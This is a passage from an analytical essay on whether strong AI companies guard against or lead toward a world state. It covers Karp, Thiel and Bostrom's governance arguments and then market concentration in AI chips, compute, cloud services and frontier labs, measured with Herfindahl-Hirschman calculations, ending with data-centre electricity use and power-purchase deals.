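Some people in the technology industry also fear a world government, but they expect hostile states or global regulators to create it and see strong companies as a protection against it. The best known are Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir. Karp argues that software companies must arm free countries against their enemies. Thiel argues that fear of technology could drive people to accept a single world state. Nick Bostrom, whom Thiel counts among his opponents, has made a more careful case for leaving advanced AI to companies.

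### Why Palantir's leaders want software companies to arm the state

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, argue that Silicon Valley owes the American state a debt. From the 1940s the federal government paid for research that led to rockets, satellites and early work on AI. The Fairchild company built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites, and for a time one Californian county produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Later the government withdrew from large projects like these, and engineers turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps.

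Karp and Zamiska want the technology industry to return to defence work. They argue that Silicon Valley could not have grown without the individual rights that free countries protect, and that those countries rely on a fragile advantage over their adversaries. Keeping that advantage will increasingly require software, and the government has left most of the development of new technology to private companies. In their view, hostile states will build AI weapons even if these companies refuse to help, so refusing would only affect who has them.

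Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book, on X on 18 April 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported four days later that it had 32 million views. In it, Palantir predicts that AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, and calls for Germany and Japan to rearm and for Americans to consider giving up their all-volunteer army. Palantir also argues that citizens may debate whether to fight a war, but that a Marine who asks for better software should get it, just as he would get a better rifle.

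None of the 22 points mentions world government, but they are relevant to step 3 because a world authority would struggle to rule several well-armed democracies. But Karp and Zamiska also want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of everyone else. If AI made the American lead large enough, the United States would be the state that nobody could defy.

Critics worry more about who would be in charge. The writer John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, reads the book as a plan for Silicon Valley to take over the American government and for an engineering elite to run it without public oversight. Byline Times' *Decoding the Technofascist Tendency in Palantir's Manifesto* cites Palantir's statement that people will forgive a decadent ruling class only if their society delivers growth and security, and interprets it as a claim that governments get their legitimacy from results rather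 than consent. This interpretation reads a lot into one sentence, though the statement does resemble the technocrat's claim that good results justify power.

The book's preface gives Ganz some support. It gives engineers a duty to help defend the country and to help define its values and purpose. Palantir's summary includes the duty to defend but omits the second, more political duty. However, joining a public debate about national values is very different from governing.

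Palantir sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, so Karp has a financial interest in his argument. He and Zamiska are open about the connection, describing the company's work as the action and the book as the theory. A company can profit from fear of a threat that is real, and governments can find out whether hostile states are building AI weapons without relying on Palantir.

The claim that free countries need strong technology companies to meet this threat is harder to defend. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt's officials chose the goals and directed scientists towards them. That history supports public control of military research at least as well as it supports reliance on companies like Palantir. The partnership that Karp and Zamiska admire also helped create the arms industry that Eisenhower warned about in 1961.

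### How Thiel thinks fear could create a world state

Thiel explained his argument in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution and developed it in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Recordings leaked, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) brought them to wide attention. He has since lectured on the subject in Rome and Nashville.

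In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist is a false saviour who gains power over the world shortly before it ends. The Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov portrayed him as a charming humanitarian in a story published in 1900, but never properly explained why whole nations would submit to him. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons provide the explanation. Once people could imagine the world being destroyed, a leader who talked about it constantly could persuade them to give up their freedom for "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament.

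Readers can assess the political argument without sharing Thiel's religion. It has five premises:

1. Technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a global catastrophe.
2. No country can remove the danger alone, so people turn to global regulation.
3. Global regulation works only if some authority can watch everyone who might build the technology and can force every state to obey.
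4. Frightened people will accept such an authority.
5. An authority with no rivals, whose subjects have nowhere to flee, will become a tyranny.

Thiel concludes that fear of technology could produce a totalitarian world state, and that people should worry about this more than about the technology.

He told Hoover that an authority would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. He cited Lord Acton's view that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and compared a world state to an East Germany that nobody could leave. He also argued that stopping technology would stop economic growth, and that people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would drift towards autocracy.

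Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that the figure Thiel describes is a technocrat, a kindly administrator who builds up global rules in the name of safety. Thiel therefore shares a fear with Wood and Davis, who count him among the planners of a technocratic world order, but he expects the technocrats to come from governments and campaign groups instead of companies. In an essay excerpted in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he and Sam Wolfe present Hans Küng, a theologian who hoped that a shared global ethic would bring world peace, as a model for such a ruler.

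Some of Thiel's reasoning is weak. He told Hoover that people should worry more about a world state because hardly anyone does. Neglect can be a good reason to work on a problem, but it doesn't make the problem more likely. Thiel also admitted that his secular reasons might not move people, saying in his third San Francisco lecture that without the Bible "you will never find it scary enough" (quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting*, 2025). For people who doubt the biblical prophecy, citing it makes a world state scarier without giving them evidence that one is likely.

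Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. He accepts that Thiel may be sincere, but argues that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with opponents they regard as servants of the Antichrist. As with Karp, Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, but it does not show that they are false.

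Palantir is a bigger problem for Thiel's argument. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* accuses him of warning about world government while promoting private intelligence companies inside the state. A world state that had to watch everyone would need software that combines huge numbers of records, which is what Palantir sells. The columnist Ross Douthat has put a similar point to Thiel, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Palantir's customers today are separate governments that use the software to protect themselves, and a defender could cite this in reply. But governments that already use the same system would find it easier to pool their data later.

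None of the five premises mentions companies, so the argument needs another premise to show that strong companies protect anyone. Karp could supply one, since well-armed countries can refuse a world authority's orders. But most of these companies are American, and Thiel thinks a world state could come from the United States. Reason quotes him calling it "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. He also said that tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance already form an "Antichrist-like system", and the US Treasury helps run much of it. Companies that strengthen the American government could therefore help either a world state or the resistance to one.

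Thiel has said little about how to ensure they help the right one. He told Hoover that he doesn't want to end globalisation, and that countries should still sign trade treaties, provided the negotiators are sceptical of free trade. In San Francisco he declined to offer a formula and urged his listeners to think for themselves. In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka found the roughly six hours of Nashville lectures, which ended in October 2026, just as inconclusive.

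### The vulnerable world hypothesis and AI treaties

In his second San Francisco lecture, Thiel said that three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" want a world government to stop science. He named Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who campaigns against building superintelligence.

Thiel mainly has in mind the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few people would use one, even if almost nobody else wanted to, and cities would soon be in ruins. According to the hypothesis, continued invention will eventually produce something like this, and civilisation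 will almost certainly be devastated unless it first develops much stronger policing and global governance.

Thiel described Bostrom's argument to Hoover as a call for effective world government with extremely effective policing. That is roughly Bostrom's remedy, but he proposes it only if some possible technology would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He does not claim to know that such a technology exists, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse the powers needed to survive one. They agree on more than Thiel's lectures suggest, since both think that controlling some technologies could take extraordinary global powers. Bostrom would consider such powers if the alternative were the end of civilisation. Thiel expects them to bring tyranny and thinks they might fail to prevent the catastrophe anyway.

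Proposals for governing AI internationally vary widely in ambition. A 2024 United Nations report recommended a scientific panel, help for countries with less expertise, and better coordination, none of which would let anyone overrule a state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a much more ambitious plan, a joint project with a monopoly on building AGI. The project is also meant to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship, so people who want global control of AI can share Thiel's fear of tyranny.

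A treaty that limits one technology is not a world government. If governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, each would still set its own taxes, run its own courts and command its own army. They could also leave the treaty, as North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later, so more than three decades of nuclear inspections had not produced an authority that no state could defy.

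Thiel could reply that North Korea helps his case. If a single rogue AI project could kill everyone, a treaty that states can leave would not be enough. Inspectors would need access to data centres in countries that never signed, and someone would have to be ready to use force against a government that refused. An authority able to do that to the United States or China would also have enough power to rule them on other subjects, whatever its founding treaty said.

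There are two good answers to this. First, states can enforce a treaty on each other without a central authority. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, and each kept the means to defend itself. Second, how much surveillance is needed depends on how much compute dangerous AI requires. As long as it takes enormous data centres of specialised chips, inspectors can count the chips without monitoring personal laptops. If better methods allowed someone to build the same system with a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to search far more places, and Thiel's remark about keystrokes would be less of an exaggeration.

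### Bostrom's case for widely owned AI companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests relying on shareholders instead of a world government. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world would own shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he offers it as an option to compare with others, not out of strong conviction.

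In his most detailed example, an American company sells shares to private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, including those of rival powers. No single country could own more than perhaps 20%. Some shares would carry more votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. It could spread its data centres across several countries to discourage seizure. It could also give a group of governments cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would shut down if, say, two-thirds of those governments stopped sending approval.

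Bostrom has three main reasons for preferring this model. First, property law is older and better tested than any institution that governments might invent for AGI. Second, wide ownership would spread influence and profits, and would give rich and powerful shareholders a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. It would also leave rival countries with less need to race against the project or sabotage it. Third, the model could realistically succeed even if AGI arrives soon, because it suits existing AI companies and needs no new treaty.

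Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than nationalisation, because the United States has only 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of people share something equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − p, so equal ownership by all Americans would score about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

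Owning shares in a company is different from controlling it, however. In Bostrom's example, which uses illustrative numbers, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000 votes each. If the company issued a million ordinary shares and 1,000 special ones, the special shareholders would own about 0.1% of the company and have half the votes. He would like votes, as well as ownership, to be spread widely, but he suggests founder shares to reassure companies that fear losing control. Founders who insisted on them could keep control of a company even if half the world's people owned part of it.

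Bostrom concedes several other risks:

- People in poor countries would have very little influence, unless governments or charities bought shares for them.
- The American government might stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, so rivals such as China might run their own projects anyway.
- Enormous profits and mass unemployment could make the company a tempting target for nationalisation, whatever earlier governments had promised.
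- If AI improved very quickly, regulators could not keep up, and the outcome would depend heavily on the values and competence of a few people in key positions.

He replies to most of these by asking what the realistic alternative is. A secret national project would give foreigners no say, and an international one might take years to set up. He also thinks a powerful company and a powerful government could check each other. That seems reasonable while they remain separate, but he accepts that rapid progress might require them to work unusually closely, which would weaken those checks. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence.

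Bostrom takes no side on how many AI companies there should be, so his model leaves open whether companies protect the world from a single ruler. If there were several, no company could easily dominate, but each would have less freedom to slow down for safety while the others raced ahead. If there were to be one, the American government might license only that company and press other countries to ban its competitors. Enforcing those bans would take much the same inspections and threats as enforcing an AI treaty, and the United States would be inspecting and threatening other countries on behalf of a private company.

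## How concentrated are AI models and computing power?

The evidence for step 1, control by a few companies, is much stronger in some parts of the AI industry than in others. Some companies design chips, others manufacture them, others rent out data centres full of them, and AI labs use them to build models. One company could dominate any of these layers while a dozen competed in the next.

### What the largest companies are spending

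*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published in June (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated that America's largest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on AI computing in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. It forecast that companies and governments worldwide would spend almost $1 trillion on data centres, so a handful of American companies would account for roughly two-thirds of the total.

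The companies' latest plans are larger. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts capital spending by five of them at as much as $828 billion this year: $220 billion by Amazon, $205 billion by Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion by Microsoft, $145 billion by Meta and $88 billion by SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, xAI. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

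These totals overstate spending on AI because capital spending covers everything a company builds or buys for long-term use, including Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Even so, very few other companies could spend on this scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

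### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For five companies with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the calculation is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight, so a company with 30% of the market adds nine times as much to the score as one with 10%. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100.

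The US Department of Justice calls a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, so the example is highly concentrated. Until 2023 the upper threshold was 2,500, so it would have counted as only moderately concentrated. Many on the American right disliked the stricter guidelines, but according to *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025), Trump's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, kept them, partly because rewriting them would be slow and expensive.

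Regulators use the index mainly to judge mergers, and a high score alone is not illegal. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If the two smallest companies in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300. The US Department of Justice treats a rise of more than 100 as significant.

### Chip design and manufacture

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google is its largest challenger. In *Who owns the world's compute?*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share, or roughly 19% of the world total, comes from chips it designed itself. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

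Any company with more than about 42% of a market raises the HHI above 1,800 by itself, since 42.5² is 1,806. Nvidia almost certainly has a larger share than that, which makes chip design highly concentrated.

Nvidia's biggest customers are trying to change this by developing their own chips. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in a year, partly because Google has begun selling its chips to others, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the companies' latest results. Amazon's chip business passed $20 billion a year this spring, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026), and Anthropic has committed to using up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Chip design may therefore become less concentrated, but these customers already own many of the data centres.

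Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon own no chip factories and rely almost entirely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make their most advanced AI chips. A 90% share for TSMC would give an HHI of at least 8,100. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits.

The companies with the tightest hold on AI hardware don't build frontier models or run clouds, which counts against the argument that cloud companies or AI labs could come to rule. If Amazon or Microsoft tried to govern other countries, TSMC and ASML, or the governments that regulate them, could cut off that company's supply of new chips.

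### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch compares different chips by converting them into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on how many operations each can perform per second.

Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds therefore probably overstates their share. That share would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% between them, but Epoch AI ranks Meta among the four largest owners.

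The published figures give an HHI of about 1,150 to 1,690 for ownership of compute, which is moderately concentrated. Google's 25% contributes 625. The other four companies own about 46% between them, which adds 529 if they all own the same amount. If none of them is larger than Google, the most they can add is about 1,066, with one company owning 25% and another 21%. The remaining 29% adds little as long as many companies share it.

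Epoch AI does not track every owner, and its *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China, so the five companies' true share may be slightly lower.

### Cloud services

Cloud companies rent out computers for ordinary business software as well as AI. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Twelve more companies had about 1% each. The HHI is

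26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

Smaller companies share the remaining 10% and would barely change the result. The world cloud market is moderately concentrated, slightly less so than a year ago, when Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those three companies' contribution to the index has since fallen from 1,410 to 1,293. Their combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has fallen back to 61%.

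Many customers have less choice than the worldwide figure suggests, because it includes companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom, which a British hospital is unlikely to use. The Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* cites a 2025 finding by the UK's competition authority that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40% of British cloud spending. Even at 30% each, the two companies would contribute 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and their competitors would add more, so the British market is highly concentrated.

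### Frontier models and the gaps between labs

The companies that build the best models often don't own the computers they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. The table gives its figures for five leading American developers in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

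| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Share of the five | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 9 |

The last column uses OpenAI's growth rate to convert gaps in compute into months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, or doubled about every six months, so a lab with half as much has about what OpenAI had six months earlier. By this measure, four of the five labs were within about five months of one another. That fits Cotra's observation that the leading companies have recently been only a few months apart.

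These gaps are rough estimates, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The figures are also a year old, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, since better methods can make up for having fewer chips.

The five shares give an HHI of about 2,220, close to the worked example and well above the American threshold. This leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading labs. If the five labs used half of the world's AI compute, each share would be halved, and together they would contribute only about 555 to the index. The higher figure is more useful for judging who can train a frontier model, and the lower one for judging who controls AI computing as a whole.

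Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates the gap since January at about four months, close to Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A closed lab that fell much more than four months behind the leader would therefore be selling something that customers could get elsewhere without paying for a licence. This pressure to keep up helps explain why all the labs keep spending so much.

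### What pushes towards concentration

Companies must spend enormous sums to train and run advanced models before any customer pays. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how this favours companies that are already large. They can afford more compute, which helps them build better models. Better models attract customers, whose payments fund more compute.

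Opening a data centre early is also valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a fairly large American data centre, one that uses 100 megawatts, earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A year's delay would cost its owner about $550 million over the centre's life, which is more than the owner would lose if the price of its electricity doubled. A company that can pay extra to open sooner can therefore increase its lead.

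Large companies can also reserve scarce chips. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including computing equipment and energy. A start-up can't sign contracts of that size, so it may have to rent computing power from a larger company.

Cloud companies have invested in the AI labs that rent computing power from them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also collects rent from Anthropic and gains when Anthropic's value rises. Marciniak warns that customers may seem to have a choice of several models when all of them depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. But these investments have also created competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic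 could hardly have challenged Google without other companies' money and chips.

Many of the same investment funds own shares in all the largest technology companies, which economists call *common ownership*. A fund with shares in both Microsoft and Google gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it may have less reason to want them to compete hard. The HHI doesn't measure this, because it is calculated as if each company were independent. The Balanced Economy Project argues that large financiers and technology companies have manufactured the AI boom together. It points out that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has partnered with Microsoft and Nvidia to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure.

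The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this well. An investor who owned and could direct all of them would probably stop them from building so many competing data centres. Instead, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more on capital investment last quarter than their operations brought in. Demand is also real, since cloud revenue grew by 39% at Amazon and 48% at Microsoft, though some of that money came from AI labs that cloud companies had invested in.

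### What pushes against it

Close competition among the leading AI labs limits what any one of them can charge or demand, and open-weight models limit it further. But these models spread control of AI software more than hardware, since people still need chips to run them.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling. GPT-4 was the most capable model available when OpenAI released it in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents, less than Anthropic was using last December, could now do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Running models is getting cheaper too. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

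As AI gets cheaper to build, many more companies can match models that were recently the most advanced. They won't necessarily catch up with the leading labs, which benefit from the same savings and spend them on larger models. Falling costs therefore seem likely to keep ordinary uses of AI competitive while the most advanced work stays with a few companies.

The cloud market provides better evidence that newcomers can break in. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time this autumn, even though Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been expanding as fast as they can.

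### Whether a bust would help the largest companies

If the spending boom ends badly, concentration could increase. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, the former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust unless regulators act first. He compares AI with the American railways. After the financial panic of 1893, many overbuilt railways went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into a few large systems.

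Fitzgerald finds that the combined *free cash flow* of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce, minus its capital spending. 王 cites a forecast by S&P Global Ratings that six hyperscalers will have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and may not recover until 2029. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about this capital spending.

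The largest companies would probably survive a bust, because their other businesses bring in money. Microsoft's operations produced almost $183 billion in cash in its last financial year. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that some would merge or sell up.

Existing merger rules might not stop cloud computing from becoming more concentrated. Suppose that Amazon bought SpaceX's cloud business, Microsoft bought CoreWeave and Google bought Anthropic's cloud business. The concentration index for the world cloud market would rise from 1,358 to 1,654. That is a large increase, but the index would still be below 1,800, so regulators who looked only at the worldwide market would have no automatic reason to object to any of the deals. They would have a much stronger case if they looked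 at national markets like Britain's, or at AI computing alone.

But a bust could also help new companies. Marciniak notes that the telecoms and internet boom of the 1990s left behind infrastructure that was still valuable after prices collapsed. Start-ups could similarly buy or rent cheap data centres after an AI bust, but they would have to move fairly quickly. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure last quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, whereas railway track and optical fibre can last for decades. Wheeler's outcome therefore seems more likely if the bust is long, because the equipment would lose much of its value before new companies could raise the money to buy it.

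### Signs of rising or falling concentration

Two of the best measures of concentration currently point in opposite directions. The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, while the three largest cloud companies' share of their market has just fallen. The two measures cover different things. Meta, for example, owns a great deal of compute but has no cloud division. The ownership figures also stop at the end of 2025. If the next ownership figures showed the five companies' share above 71%, the recent fall in cloud concentration would be much less reassuring.

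The clearest warning sign of concentration in frontier models would be a growing gap between the leader and everyone else, especially if open-weight models went from four months behind to a year behind. Cotra warns that even the same gap in months would matter more if AI progress sped up. Another warning sign would be a rise in the leading labs' share of all AI compute, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years.

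Concentration would be falling if labs could easily switch cloud providers or owned more of their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to, or if companies outside the five largest owners bought a growing share of new chips. The next downturn will be a harder test, because newcomers that grew while funding was plentiful may lose their data centres when lenders demand repayment.

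## How much control over electricity do AI companies have?

According to step 1 of the argument, the companies that own most of the world's AI compute also control energy. That claim usually merges four relationships. A company can use electricity, as every household does, contract for it years ahead, own power plants, or decide who else gets electricity and on what terms, as a grid operator does in a shortage. Using a great deal of electricity makes a company an important customer, but deciding who else gets it would give the company real power over other people, because hardly anyone can do without electricity.

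### Data centres' share of electricity

Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. They used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* the IEA projects 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its newest outlook gives a similar figure, roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (November 2026).

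Much of this electricity runs ordinary computing, such as email and company records. The IEA (2026) expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025, or roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity.

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in a few places. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office, and about a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand in the United States to 2030, and more than half in Japan.

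Companies usually announce projects in gigawatts (GW), which measure power at a given moment. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

The world used about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. A one-gigawatt data centre would use about 0.03% of that, so a company would need about 330 of them to use a tenth of the world's electricity. But a single one could matter a great deal in a small country, since it would use about a quarter as much electricity as all of Ireland.

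### What power purchase agreements and co-location give the buyer

Technology companies mostly secure electricity through *power purchase agreements* (PPAs), long-term contracts to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. The plant usually feeds the public grid, and the data centre draws from that grid, perhaps hundreds of miles away. Under some PPAs, the two sides only pay each other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If the agreed price is $60 per megawatt-hour, the buyer pays the plant $10 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $50, and the plant pays the buyer $15 when it is $75.

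A power purchase agreement (PPA) gives the buyer a predictable price and the plant's owner a predictable income, which helps the owner borrow. Normally, it doesn't let the buyer run the plant, and it doesn't keep the buyer supplied with power when the grid fails.

In *co-location*, a data centre is built beside a power plant and connects on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* describes this configuration in detail. Electricity can reach the data centre without crossing the public network, and other customers get what is left. If the plant used to supply the public, co-location can take that supply away.

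### Who owns, pays and regulates in three deals

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy about 835 megawatts (MW) for 20 years from Three Mile Island Unit 1, a Pennsylvania reactor that Constellation had closed five years earlier. At full output all year, the reactor would produce 7.3 TWh. Constellation still owns the reactor and is paying for the restart, with the help of a $1 billion federal loan. The IEA reports a target date of 2027. Microsoft cannot restart the reactor itself, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to approve the restart.

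Amazon came closer to having its own supply. It bought a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and arranged to take power directly from the plant's operator, Talen Energy. In November 2024, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission and wholesale electricity sales between states, rejected an agreement the companies needed to expand the arrangement.

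After the regulator's decision, Talen and Amazon rewrote the deal to make Amazon an unusually large retail customer instead of giving it a private connection to the plant. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes a 17-year contract for up to 1,920 MW, about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. The American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania* explains that Susquehanna supplies the public grid, Talen sells the electricity to Amazon as a retailer, and the local utility, PPL, delivers it. Utility Dive reports that deliveries will increase in stages, reaching between 1,680 and 1,920 MW in 2032.

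Google's parent company, Alphabet, went further and bought the energy developer Intersect. Alphabet (2025) announced that it would pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on Intersect's debts, and the purchase closed on 10 March 2026. Alphabet got Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of energy and data-centre projects under construction or in development. One of these puts a data centre and a power plant side by side in Haskell County, Texas.

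Alphabet did not buy the plants that Intersect was already running in Texas and California. Intersect's shareholders, including Google, moved its grid-connected power business into a separate company called IPX Power, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*. The deal therefore gave Alphabet energy projects meant mainly for its own data centres, and excluded most of Intersect's business of selling electricity to others. The price was less than 3% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, so it could afford many more such purchases.

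### Who decides which data centres get connected

In many places, the wait for a grid connection limits AI companies more than the price of electricity does. In Texas, large users' requests to connect new demand rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state has never used more than 85 GW at once. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the requests in the 2024 queue. British developers have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

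Developers will never build most of these projects. They often apply in several places and keep whichever site gets connected first, so grid operators can't easily tell how much to build. Many operators now demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready.

The rules for co-location have changed quickly since the Susquehanna dispute. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Illinois to the East Coast. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear, and told it to offer several kinds of service. A data centre that wants a guaranteed supply usually has to wait for any necessary network upgrades. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data centre willing to accept interruptions could connect sooner. FERC also limited how far existing plants can withdraw capacity from the public grid to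 serve a data centre next door, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads*.

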